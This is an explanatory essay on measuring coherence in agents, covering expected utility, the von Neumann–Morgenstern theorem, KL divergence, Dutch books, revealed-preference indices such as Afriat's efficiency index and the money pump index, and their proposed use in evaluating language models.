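# Coherence as a measure of rationality, and whether minimising inconsistency yields expected-utility choice

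## Beliefs, utilities, policies and divergence

Coherence is the fit among an agent's own beliefs, preferences and actions, whether or not the beliefs are true or the aims good. An agent is any person, organisation or machine that forms expectations about the world and chooses what to do. We usually judge agents from outside, by their results, as when we judge a doctor by the patients who recover or an investor by the return. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes one such measure for AI systems, called the time horizon. It is the length of task at which a system succeeds about half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The time horizon measures what a system can do, but not what it believes or wants. A measure of coherence instead compares the agent's beliefs, preferences and actions with one another, using no outside standard of success. How much this comparison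 can reveal about an agent's rationality is an open question.

There is some reason to expect that minimising inconsistency yields much of expected-utility choice, since standard decision theory is itself mostly about internal consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes it as "a minimal account of rationality", which does not cover whether the agent's desires are appropriate or its beliefs reasonable.

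### The parts of an agent

In Levine's set-up, the world is in some state at each step, and the agent cannot see that state directly. The agent receives a noisy, partial observation of it and then acts. The world then moves to a new state that depends on the old state, the act and chance. The agent's world model is its probabilistic account of how the world works: how likely each observation is in each state, and how likely each next state is given the present state and the act. This model can be false even if the agent's goal is harmless and its reasoning is faultless. In Levine's example, a delivery drone sets its pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the destination.

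The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the hidden state, given everything it has seen and done so far. The agent updates this belief with each observation, but its world model stays fixed in this set-up. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's next action from what it has seen so far. Together, the world model and policy assign a probability to every complete course of events. This is the product of the probabilities of the first state, each observation given its state, each action under the policy, and each change of state. These probabilities are the agent's forecast of what will happen, including its own actions, if it follows the policy.

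Goals enter through a utility function u, which assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent wants more. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o)

An agent might have to choose between a safe act, which gives utility 0.5 for certain, and a risky act, which gives utility 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky act has expected utility 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the safe act, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the safe act.

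Regret is the expected utility an agent loses by not choosing the best available act. An agent that takes the risky act has a regret of 0.1, and one that takes it half the time has a regret of 0.05. These figures assume that 0.4 is the real chance of success. If the real chance were 0.7 and the agent still believed it was 0.4, taking the safe act would have a regret of 0 by the agent's probabilities and 0.2 by the real ones. Regret can therefore be an internal or an external measure, depending on whether it is calculated from the agent's probabilities or the real ones.

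### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 need a meaning, and the classical way to supply one is through preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the central result in 1944. A lottery, in their sense, is a probability distribution over outcomes. Their theorem concerns an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
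- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in the agent's ranking, some chance mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: if the agent mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, its preference between them stays as it was.

Preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes L at least as much as M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

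To assign an outcome a utility, one finds the lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good, a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926. The safe outcome has a utility of 0.5 because the agent considers it exactly as good as a fair coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. The risky act offers only a 0.4 chance of the best outcome, so it is worse than the coin toss and therefore worse than the safe act.

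The order of the outcomes alone would not determine which act is better. Lowering the safe outcome's utility from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the risky act the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar reversal, in which a walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for carrying an umbrella and 10 for walking dry without one, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. If they are 2, 4 and 8, leaving it at home does, by 4.4 to 4.

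The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function can represent them. It gives no reason why an agent must have such preferences, and whether rationality demands them is disputed. As the same encyclopedia article sets out, an argument from the theorem to the rule "maximise expected utility" needs two further premises: that the axioms are the axioms of rational preference, and that an agent whose preferences fit the representation actually has the beliefs it describes and prefers acts with higher expected utility. The mathematics supports neither premise. Against the second, the philosophers Hampton, Zynda, Meacham and Weisberg have pointed out that the same preferences also fit a rival description, in which the agent's degrees of belief break the laws of probability and it fails to maximise expected utility.

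*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay that argues for expected utility, also concedes that someone can choose as if he had put a price on a life without having a particular price in mind. Its example is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. Suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and is offered nothing in between. A price of $510,000 fits his choices as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have allowed himself to think of a figure.

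### Surprise, entropy and divergence

To measure how well a model fits behaviour, we need a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is built from surprise. If an observer gave an event probability q, their surprise when it happens is −log q, which is zero if they were certain of the event and grows as q falls. With natural logarithms, an observer who gives the risky act a 0.4 chance of success has a surprise of 0.916 if it succeeds and 0.511 if it fails.

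The entropy of a distribution p is the average surprise of someone who expects exactly p. For the risky act it is 0.4 × 0.916 + 0.6 × 0.511, or 0.673. Now let an optimist put the chance of success at 0.9 while the real chance stays at 0.4. The optimist's surprise is only 0.105 at a success but 2.303 at a failure, and failures come six times in ten, so the average is 1.424. That average is the cross-entropy: the average surprise, measured by q, of outcomes that follow p. It exceeds the entropy by 0.751, and this excess is the KL divergence, the average extra surprise of someone who expects q when outcomes follow p:

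KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) · log [p(x) / q(x)] = cross-entropy − entropy of p

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is not a distance, because the order of the distributions matters. If the real chance of success is 0.4 and the observer expects 0.9, the divergence is 0.751, but swapping the two values gives 0.551. The difference is extreme when the observer is certain of success. If the real chance is 0.4, the divergence is then infinite, because failures occur that the observer held to be impossible, whereas swapping the values gives 0.916. Anyone who builds a coherence measure on KL therefore has to decide whether the model or the behaviour goes first, and that decision can change the result.

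For a pure predictor, minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising KL divergence. Levine gives the example of training a language model, which lowers the model's average surprisal on human text. This average is the cross-entropy, and it equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of human writing. Changing the model does not affect that entropy, so lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the KL divergence.

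When an agent's actions can change p, minimising KL divergence and minimising cross-entropy can lead to different choices, because the two measures differ by the entropy of p. Suppose q is fixed at a 0.9 chance of success and the agent chooses the real chance. KL divergence is lowest, at zero, when the real chance is also 0.9, so minimising it leads the agent to reproduce q, including its failures. Cross-entropy is 0.325 at that chance and lowest, at 0.105, when success is certain, so minimising it leads the agent to produce the most likely outcome under q every time.

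### The softmax policy

In the safe-or-risky choice, an agent that maximises expected utility always takes the safe act, however small its advantage. An agent with a softmax policy chooses each act with probability proportional to exp(EU/λ), where λ > 0 sets the randomness, so the size of the advantage matters. With λ = 0.1, the weights are e⁵ ≈ 148.4 for the safe act and e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for the risky act, which give probabilities of about 0.731 and 0.269.

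| λ | Probability of safe act | Probability of risky act | Expected utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.499 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.473 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.452 | 0.048 |

The agent's probability of choosing the better act approaches 1 as λ falls towards zero and 1/2 as λ grows. At λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the worse act more than a quarter of the time, but the regret is small because the two acts are almost equally good.

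The value of λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, doubling every utility leaves the represented preferences between lotteries unchanged. But doubling them here, with λ still at 0.1, raises the probability of the safe act from 0.731 to 0.881. Adding a constant to every utility does not change this probability. A softmax policy therefore specifies how large a utility difference must be to reliably decide the choice, which the preferences do not determine.

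The same policy also maximises the sum of expected utility and λ times the policy's entropy. With λ = 0.1, an agent that always takes the safe act scores 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, while the softmax agent scores 0.473 + 0.1 × 0.582, or about 0.531. Randomness has value in itself under this criterion, although it lowers expected utility by 0.027.

### What can cohere with what

The word "coherence" covers at least three relations, and an agent can have one without the others.

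Coherence among beliefs concerns probabilities alone. An agent that gives the risky act a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure is incoherent before it chooses anything, because the two probabilities should sum to 1. Such an error can lead the agent to accept a certain loss. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone who assigns a probability of 60% to heads and 70% to tails. This person values a gamble that returns 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails at 1.04 apples, and so will trade a whole apple for it and lose 0.2 apples either way. Many formal models of belief cannot represent such conflicts; a Bayesian network, for example, always represents one consistent distribution. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020) introduces a model that can represent them, which makes it possible to study how an agent resolves them.

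Coherence among choices concerns what an agent prefers or picks across different occasions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are conditions of this kind. The standard example of incoherence is a preference cycle, such as preferring onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. A person with these preferences starts with a mushroom slice, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, and ends with the original slice and a penny less.

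An agent's probabilities and choices can each be coherent even when its actions do not fit its beliefs and goals. Suppose the agent believes that the risky act succeeds with probability 0.4, has the utilities given above, and takes the risky act every time. Its probabilities sum to 1, and its choices never conflict with one another. An observer who saw only the choices could attribute them to an expected-utility maximiser who puts the chance of success at 0.6, or who values the safe outcome at 0.3. The observer could find the fault only by comparing the choices with the agent's actual beliefs and utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws nearly the same distinction, between having consistent preferences and preferring the means that serve one's ends. Expected utility theory seems to prescribe both, and the representation theorems seem to merge them into a single demand, but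 there are many ways to have consistent preferences, and perhaps not all of them amount to preferring the means that serve one's ends.

Checking an agent's actions against its beliefs and goals requires expressing all of them in a common form. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (2026) uses one probability model to combine a belief about the state of the world, a utility on outcomes, and a model of how act and state determine the outcome. It then treats choice as reducing the conflict within that combined model. Other proposals write the goal as a probability distribution, so that KL divergence can be used to compare it with the outcomes the agent expects.

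All such measures need evidence about the agent's beliefs and goals beyond its choices, because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. An observer can infer more from behaviour if the utility is known. Levine reports a theorem of Richens and Everitt about agents that keep their regret low across many altered versions of their environment. Under certain conditions, such an agent's responses determine an approximate causal model of whatever bears on its utility. This is less useful for measuring coherence, because the method assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal. It would be circular to then use the model to test whether the agent acts well given its own beliefs and goals.

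## Measuring incoherence in beliefs and in choices

The laws of probability and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms classify agents only as coherent or incoherent. Someone whose probabilities for rain and for no rain add up to 1.01 breaks the laws of probability, and so does someone whose probabilities add up to 1.9. To compare the two, we need degrees of incoherence. Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed several measures, which can rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

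### Guaranteed betting losses

An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it gives to that claim. Suppose Ada has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.6 in no rain. If she treats her credences as fair prices, she will pay 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it rains and another 0.6 for a ticket that returns 1 if it does not. She pays 1.2 in total and exactly one ticket returns 1, so she loses 0.2 whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each of which the agent considers fair, that together lose money in every case. If both of Ada's credences were 0.4, she would sell the two tickets for 0.8 in total and then have to pay out 1.

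The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that, for a finite list of events, no Dutch book exists against an agent if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all its credences. The "if" direction is easy to prove. If a distribution agrees with the credences, every bet priced at those credences has an expected gain of zero under it, and so does any sum of such bets. A sum with an average of zero cannot be negative in every case, so no Dutch book exists.

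Conversely, a geometric argument shows that anyone with incoherent credences is open to a Dutch book. We can write Ada's credences as the point (0.6, 0.6) and the two outcomes as (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. The coherent credences are the weighted averages of the outcomes, which here form the straight line between them. From any point off that line, the direction of the shortest route to it gives the stakes of a Dutch book. Ada's shortest route lowers both credences equally, so the bets against her have equal stakes.

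Whether or not such a loss proves Ada irrational, its size offers a way to grade her credences. The difficulty is that a gambler who doubles the stakes also doubles her loss, although her credences are the same as before. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, therefore divide the guaranteed loss by the size of the bets, a step they call normalisation. The size of a single bet can be its stake, the most the agent could lose on it, or the most the gambler could lose on it. For several bets, one can divide by the sum of their sizes or by the largest. The rate of incoherence is the highest ratio that any set of bets can reach. For Ada, equal stakes give the highest ratio under all six combinations, but the ratios themselves differ by a factor of five:

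| Size of each bet | Loss divided by the sum of sizes | Loss divided by the largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Its stake (1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Ada's largest possible loss on it (0.6) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The gambler's largest possible loss on it (0.4) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of normalisation can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Ada makes the same mistake about a coin toss, with credences of 0.6 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Ben has credences of 0.63 in rain and 0.63 in no rain, but his credences about the coin are a coherent 0.5 and 0.5. If we divide by the sum of the stakes, Ada's rate is still 0.1, because betting against her on the coin as well doubles both the loss and the stakes. Ben's rate is 0.13, which makes him more incoherent than Ada. If we divide by the largest stake, Ada's rate is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.26, so Ada is more incoherent. The ranking changes because dividing by the largest stake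 adds separate mistakes together, while dividing by the sum measures only the worst one.

Schervish and colleagues point out that dividing the guaranteed loss by the agent's largest possible loss can give a small mistake and a large one the same rate of incoherence. Someone who pays 1.01 for a certain return of 1 has a rate of 1, and so does someone who pays 2, because in both cases the guaranteed loss is also the largest possible loss. If we divide by the stake instead, the rates are 0.01 and 1, which fits the intuition that the second mistake is much worse.

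### Distance from coherence, and accuracy

The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel measure incoherence as the distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones. For Ada's credences about rain, the nearest coherent pair is (0.5, 0.5), so the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

Squared distance gives small errors less weight relative to large ones than betting loss does. The agent in the previous section who gave the risky act a 0.4 chance of success and a 0.7 chance of failure has a guaranteed loss of 0.1 on unit bets and a squared distance of 0.005. Ada is therefore twice as incoherent as this agent by betting loss, but four times as incoherent by squared distance. So even when two measures rank agents in the same order, they can differ on how much more coherent one agent is than another.

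Distance has the advantage of being connected to accuracy. We can score a set of credences by its squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value of its claim (1 if true, 0 if false). Ada's error is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. The coherent pair (0.5, 0.5) has an error of 0.50 either way. Ada could therefore know, before seeing the weather, that this pair is more accurate than her own.

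This holds for every incoherent agent because of Pythagoras' theorem. At the nearest coherent point, the line to the agent's credences and the line to any possible outcome meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from the credences to the outcome is therefore at least the sum of the squared lengths of those two lines. So whatever happens, moving to the nearest coherent point lowers the error by at least the squared distance moved. For Ada, the squared distance moved is 0.02, and the error falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

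The accuracy-dominance theorem extends the result from squared error to any error score that is continuous, adds up over claims and is strictly proper. Under any such score, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate in every possible case, and no coherent set has such an alternative. A score is strictly proper if an agent with coherent credences always expects its own credences to have the lowest error. Absolute error is not strictly proper, because someone who gives rain a 0.6 chance expects a lower error from a credence of 1 (0.40) than from a credence of 0.6 (0.48). Under absolute error, Ada's pair and the pair (0.5, 0.5) both score 1 whether or not it rains, and no coherent pair beats hers in both cases. The accuracy argument for coherence therefore depends on a prior argument for strictly proper scores.

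Even with squared error, not every step towards coherence improves accuracy. Ada could make her credences coherent by lowering only her credence in rain, from 0.6 to 0.4. Her error would then rise from 0.52 to 0.72 if it rained and fall to 0.32 if it did not. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.49 and 0.51 are more accurate than her present pair in both cases.

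The most familiar repair, dividing the credences by their sum, can fail in the same way. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in rain and 0.3 in no rain. Dividing by 1.2 gives (0.75, 0.25), which is also the coherent pair p that minimises KL(p‖q) when q is the original pair. If it rains, this repair raises the squared error from 0.10 to 0.125. Subtracting 0.1 from each credence instead gives (0.8, 0.2), the nearest coherent pair by squared distance, and lowers the error by 0.02 whether it rains or not. To guarantee a gain in accuracy, an agent has to measure distance in a way that matches how it measures error.

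De Bona and Staffel reach a similar conclusion in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017). They show that, for suitable pairs of measures, preferring less incoherent credences is compatible with preferring more accurate ones, but not equivalent to it. Some ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy, such as moving straight towards the nearest coherent credences, even if the agent stops partway. If Ada moves both credences to 0.55, her error falls to 0.505 in either case.

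Comparisons between two agents have weaker support. When the measures of distance and accuracy match, an agent's distance from coherence equals the largest improvement in accuracy that some other set of credences would guarantee. An agent closer to coherence therefore forgoes less guaranteed accuracy, but is not necessarily more accurate. For example, a coherent forecaster with a credence of 0.9 in rain has an error of 1.62 on a dry day, three times Ada's. Babic argues that comparisons of rationality among incoherent agents are too sensitive to luck, because Bayesian updating can make such an agent more incoherent, depending on the data.

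### Purchases and Afriat's theorem

Economists mostly measure incoherence in choices using purchases, because prices show what else a shopper could have bought. A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first, and the preference is strict if the other costs less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one is strict.

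The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function that every purchase maximises within its budget. Concave means that extra goods add less and less utility. Afriat's theorem requires only a list of purchases that an observer can collect, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires the agent's preferences between all possible lotteries. But Afriat's theorem concerns utility without probabilities, so passing GARP does not show that an agent maximises expected utility.

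Suppose Carol buys two goods on two occasions. At prices (2, 1) she buys the bundle (4, 2), and at prices (1, 2) she buys (2, 4). Each purchase costs her 10, and each time the other bundle would have cost 8. She has therefore revealed a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

Afriat's proof shows why no utility function fits. If one did, we could give each purchase t a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, the value of an extra unit of money on that occasion, so that for any two purchases s and t:

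uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t)

For Carol this means u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible if λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive.

### The efficiency index and the money pump index

Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, or efficiency index, which measures how far purchases are from satisfying GARP. We calculate it by multiplying every budget by a number e between 0 and 1. A purchase then reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which GARP holds. Carol's cycle disappears once her budgets of 10 shrink to 8, so her index is 0.8. A shopper who satisfies GARP has an index of 1.

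Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), instead calculate how much a trader could earn from the cycle. The trader buys (4, 2) for 8 when prices are (1, 2) and sells it to Carol for 10 when prices are (2, 1), then makes the same profit on (2, 4) in the other direction. The money pump index is the trader's total profit divided by the shopper's total spending:

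money pump index = [(10 − 8) + (10 − 8)] / (10 + 10) = 0.2

The two indices agree for Carol (1 − 0.8 = 0.2), but only because both halves of her cycle are the same size. Suppose Dan also spends 10 each time, buying (5, 0) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 3.5) at prices (1, 2). His other bundle would have cost 9.5 the first time and 5 the second.

| Shopper | Cost of the other bundle on each occasion | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
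|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 8 and 8 | 0.80 | 0.200 |
| Dan | 9.5 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.275 |

Dan is closer to rational than Carol by the efficiency index, but further away by the money pump index. The efficiency index depends only on the weakest link in the cycle, because breaking one link removes the cycle, whereas the money pump index adds up all the links. The gap between the indices can be as wide as possible when there are more than two purchases. Echenique and colleagues construct a cycle of three purchases in which the efficiency index is exactly 1, as if there were no violation, while the money pump index can be arbitrarily close to 1.

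Echenique and colleagues also applied their index to the food purchases of 494 American households between 1991 and 1993. GARP was violated by 396 of them, so a yes-or-no test would class four in five households as irrational. But the money pump index was centred on about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. They could not reject the hypothesis that the households were rational and that errors in the recorded prices had produced the violations. The index is laborious to calculate in full, because 26 purchases per household allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles.

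The efficiency index is much more widely used, often with the explanation that a shopper with an index of 0.8 wastes 20% of their income. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021), Echenique objects that waste implies some level of welfare the shopper could have reached for less money, but no utility function fits this shopper's choices. He gives an example with an index of 0.8 in which the shopper could have spent 35% less on the same two bundles by buying each one on the occasion when they bought the other. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024), Polisson and Quah interpret the index more carefully, as describing a shopper who has utility targets and spends more than necessary to reach them.

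Echenique also shows that the index may not reflect how often an agent is inconsistent. In his example, Alice and Bob each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8 because a single conflicting pair of purchases determines the index. The size of the largest consistent subset of the data would distinguish them, since it is nine purchases for Alice and five for Bob. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* traces that measure to Houtman and Maks in 1985. The measure reflects only how many purchases one must discard, not how serious the conflict is, so Carol and Dan both score one out of two.

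All these scores also depend on the prices and budgets. If one budget is so much larger than another that the shopper could not have used the smaller one to buy the bundle chosen with the larger, the two purchases cannot form a cycle, whatever the shopper's tastes. Researchers therefore often compare their subjects with simulated shoppers who choose at random. Echenique warns that even this comparison may fail, because two sets of budgets can look equally demanding for random shoppers and still give different scores for the same unstable tastes.

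### Penalties for language models

In *Revealed Rationality*, the MIT economist Andrews (2026) proposes using violation measures to evaluate and train language models. Andrews notes that a developer could generate large numbers of artificial betting and budget problems, put them to the model, and calculate the violation from its answers, without anyone supplying correct answers or rating the responses. Because the theorems are "if and only if" results, if a model's answers pass, no further test of those answers can show that they violate the same standard of rationality.

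For beliefs, Andrews's penalty is the guaranteed betting loss divided by the sum of the stakes, which would be 0.1 for Ada. As the comparison with Ben showed, this penalty depends only on the worst mistake, so correcting lesser mistakes during training would not improve the score. For choices, the penalty is 1 minus the efficiency index. Andrews accepts that Echenique's objections apply to this index, but a tiny change in the choices can make the money pump index jump, which is a practical drawback for training. If Dan moved his second bundle along its budget line until it cost just over 10 at the earlier prices, his money pump index would drop abruptly from about 0.25 to 0, while his efficiency index would approach 1 smoothly. Andrews also proves that if prices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the efficiency index almost never equals 1 when GARP fails, which deals with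 cases like the cycle of three purchases.

The third penalty comes closest to expected utility, because it tests beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget between claims that each pay out in one state of the world. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the exact condition under which such choices fit a single probability distribution and a single concave utility function. For example, suppose an agent has a budget of 10, rain units cost 2 and dry-weather units cost 1. The agent buys 4 rain units and 2 dry-weather units. Since extra money is worth less to an agent that already has more, this agent must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. Then, with a budget of 20, rain units cost 1 and dry-weather units cost 2, and the agent buys 6 rain units and 7 dry-weather units. By the same reasoning, it must now think dry weather at least twice as likely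 as rain. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 19 at the first prices, more than the agent's budget of 10. But no single probability of rain fits both choices. Andrews measures the violation by shrinking the larger payoffs until the conflict disappears, which gives a penalty of about 0.14 here.

Andrews did not train a model with any of these penalties, so their effect on behaviour is unknown. He also stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent while pursuing a terrible objective, and he treats the penalties as an addition to other training signals.

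Existing tests of language models mostly use the efficiency index. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, 25 budget decisions in each of four domains: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5's average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test of a GPT model, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, with 100 simulations of each model in each domain. All four scored significantly higher than simulated agents that chose at random.

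These high scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each decision in the 2023 experiment involved only two goods, and Andrews expects richer problems to be more demanding. An agent can also score a perfect 1 by spending half of every budget on each good, since that rule maximises the product of the two quantities. A high index therefore shows that the answers follow a consistent pattern, but not that the model weighed one bundle against another. The pattern may also depend on the prompt. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such results as sensitive to the prompt, model, model version and domain. It also raises the question of what counts as a budget for a language model, since the theory assumes one agent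 that chooses from explicit budgets. Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, extends the method to moral survey questions that each model answers repeatedly with different, overlapping sets of options.

Language models do worse on probabilities. Andrews describes an experiment in which Paleka and colleagues asked models to forecast logically related events, such as a claim and its negation, and calculated how much an adversary could gain from inconsistencies between the forecasts. They found substantial inconsistency even in models that reason at length before answering. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The accuracy-dominance theorem does not guarantee this correlation, so the finding is useful evidence that incoherence can serve as a proxy for inaccuracy before the outcomes are known.

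Before judging whether a model's beliefs are coherent, we need to know whether its stated probabilities are beliefs at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. A belief is defective if it is false, but training on text alone selects internal states for how well they predict the next word, even if they are false. A model further trained to give truthful answers can have states that are defective when false, as beliefs are. On this view, a Dutch book against a model trained only on text would reveal a feature of the text, not irrationality in the model.

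Even if a model's stated probabilities are beliefs, they may not be the ones it acts on. In a 2026 study that Andrews also describes, Yamin and colleagues asked language models for probability estimates in decision tasks and found that the estimates did not fully explain the models' choices. Testing the estimates and the choices separately could miss this kind of conflict.

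## Scoring an agent by the gap between its world model and its behaviour

A score has to compare an agent's beliefs and actions directly to detect a conflict between them. An observer can work out which policy the agent's world model and goals imply, then measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from it. Several researchers have published such scores, but none has become standard. The scores differ in how they derive the implied policy, how they measure the departure and where they get the world model.

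### The general form

Let π be the observed policy, π* the implied policy and h a situation, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far. A natural score averages the KL divergence between the two policies over the situations that the agent meets:

D = average over h of KL(π(· | h) ‖ π*(· | h))

D is zero only if the agent chooses every act with exactly the probability implied by its beliefs and goals. Otherwise, D is the average extra surprise of an observer who expects the agent to follow those beliefs and goals.

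The same formula compares two forecasts of whole sequences of events, one made with the observed policy and the other with the implied policy. Both forecasts use the agent's world model, so everything except the action probabilities cancels in their ratio. The KL divergence between the forecasts is therefore the sum of the policy divergences at each step, with each situation weighted by its expected frequency under the agent's model. An agent with a false model will meet other situations in practice, so averaging over real situations can give a different score.

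A world model and a utility function give each act an expected utility, but they do not determine how often an imperfect agent will choose it. To predict that, the observer has to assume a choice rule, such as always taking the best act or following a softmax policy with some value of λ. The rule assumed can affect which of two agents looks more coherent.

### When the better chooser scores worse

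In the safe-or-risky choice, the softmax policy with λ = 0.1 takes the safe act with probability 0.731. If this is the implied policy, an agent that takes the safe act 60% of the time has a score of

0.6 × log(0.6/0.731) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.269) ≈ 0.040 nats

where a nat is the unit of surprise for natural logarithms. An agent that always takes the safe act scores log(1/0.731), or about 0.313 nats. This is nearly eight times as much, although the agent's regret is zero.

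| Probability of safe act | Divergence at λ = 0.1 | Divergence at λ = 0.02 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.731 | 0 | 0.769 | 0.027 |
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 1.334 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 1.814 | 0.050 |
| 0.35 | 0.316 | 2.609 | 0.065 |
| 0 | 1.313 | 5.007 | 0.100 |

At λ = 0.1, an agent that decides by a fair coin toss scores as more coherent than one that always chooses correctly. An agent that takes the worse act 65% of the time scores about the same as the agent that always chooses correctly.

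This happens because the softmax policy maximises expected utility plus λ times entropy, and the divergence measures how far an agent falls short of that maximum:

D = [0.531 − (expected utility + 0.1 × entropy)] / 0.1

The agent that always takes the safe act has an expected utility of 0.5 and an entropy of 0, so it falls short by 0.031, which gives the score of 0.313. This penalty is entirely for its lack of randomness. The 60% agent loses 0.04 in expected utility but gains 0.067 from its entropy. The score is reasonable if the agent values randomness at this rate. If the observer uses the softmax policy only to allow for human or mechanical error, the score penalises an agent for making fewer errors than expected.

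With λ = 0.02, the order of the agents in the table matches their regret. For any fixed policy, λ times the divergence approaches the regret as λ falls towards zero, but the divergence grows without limit if the agent sometimes takes the worse act. In the extreme case, the implied policy always takes the best act. It gives the risky act a probability of 0, so the logarithm in the KL formula becomes infinite if the agent ever takes that act. An agent that takes it once in a million choices therefore gets the same infinite score as one that always takes it.

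Reversing the order of the policies solves this problem but creates another. If the implied policy is deterministic, KL(π*‖π) is −log of the probability that the agent takes the best act. This score is 0.511 for the 60% agent and about one millionth for the agent that slips once in a million. But if the implied policy is softmax, the score is infinite for the perfect chooser, because that agent never takes the risky act and the softmax policy sometimes does.

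### Fitting the randomness to the agent

The closest published relative of this score avoids choosing λ in advance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), searches for the softmax policy that best predicts the agent and compares it with a uniform guess:

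MEG(π) = maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(a | h) − log(1/N)]

Here β is 1/λ, π_β is the softmax policy with that β, and N is the number of available acts. For several decisions, the measure is the sum of these terms. The softmax policy is the most random policy that reaches a given level of expected utility, so using it to predict the agent's acts assumes only a degree of competence.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best softmax policy also goes towards it 80% of the time and gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is therefore 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

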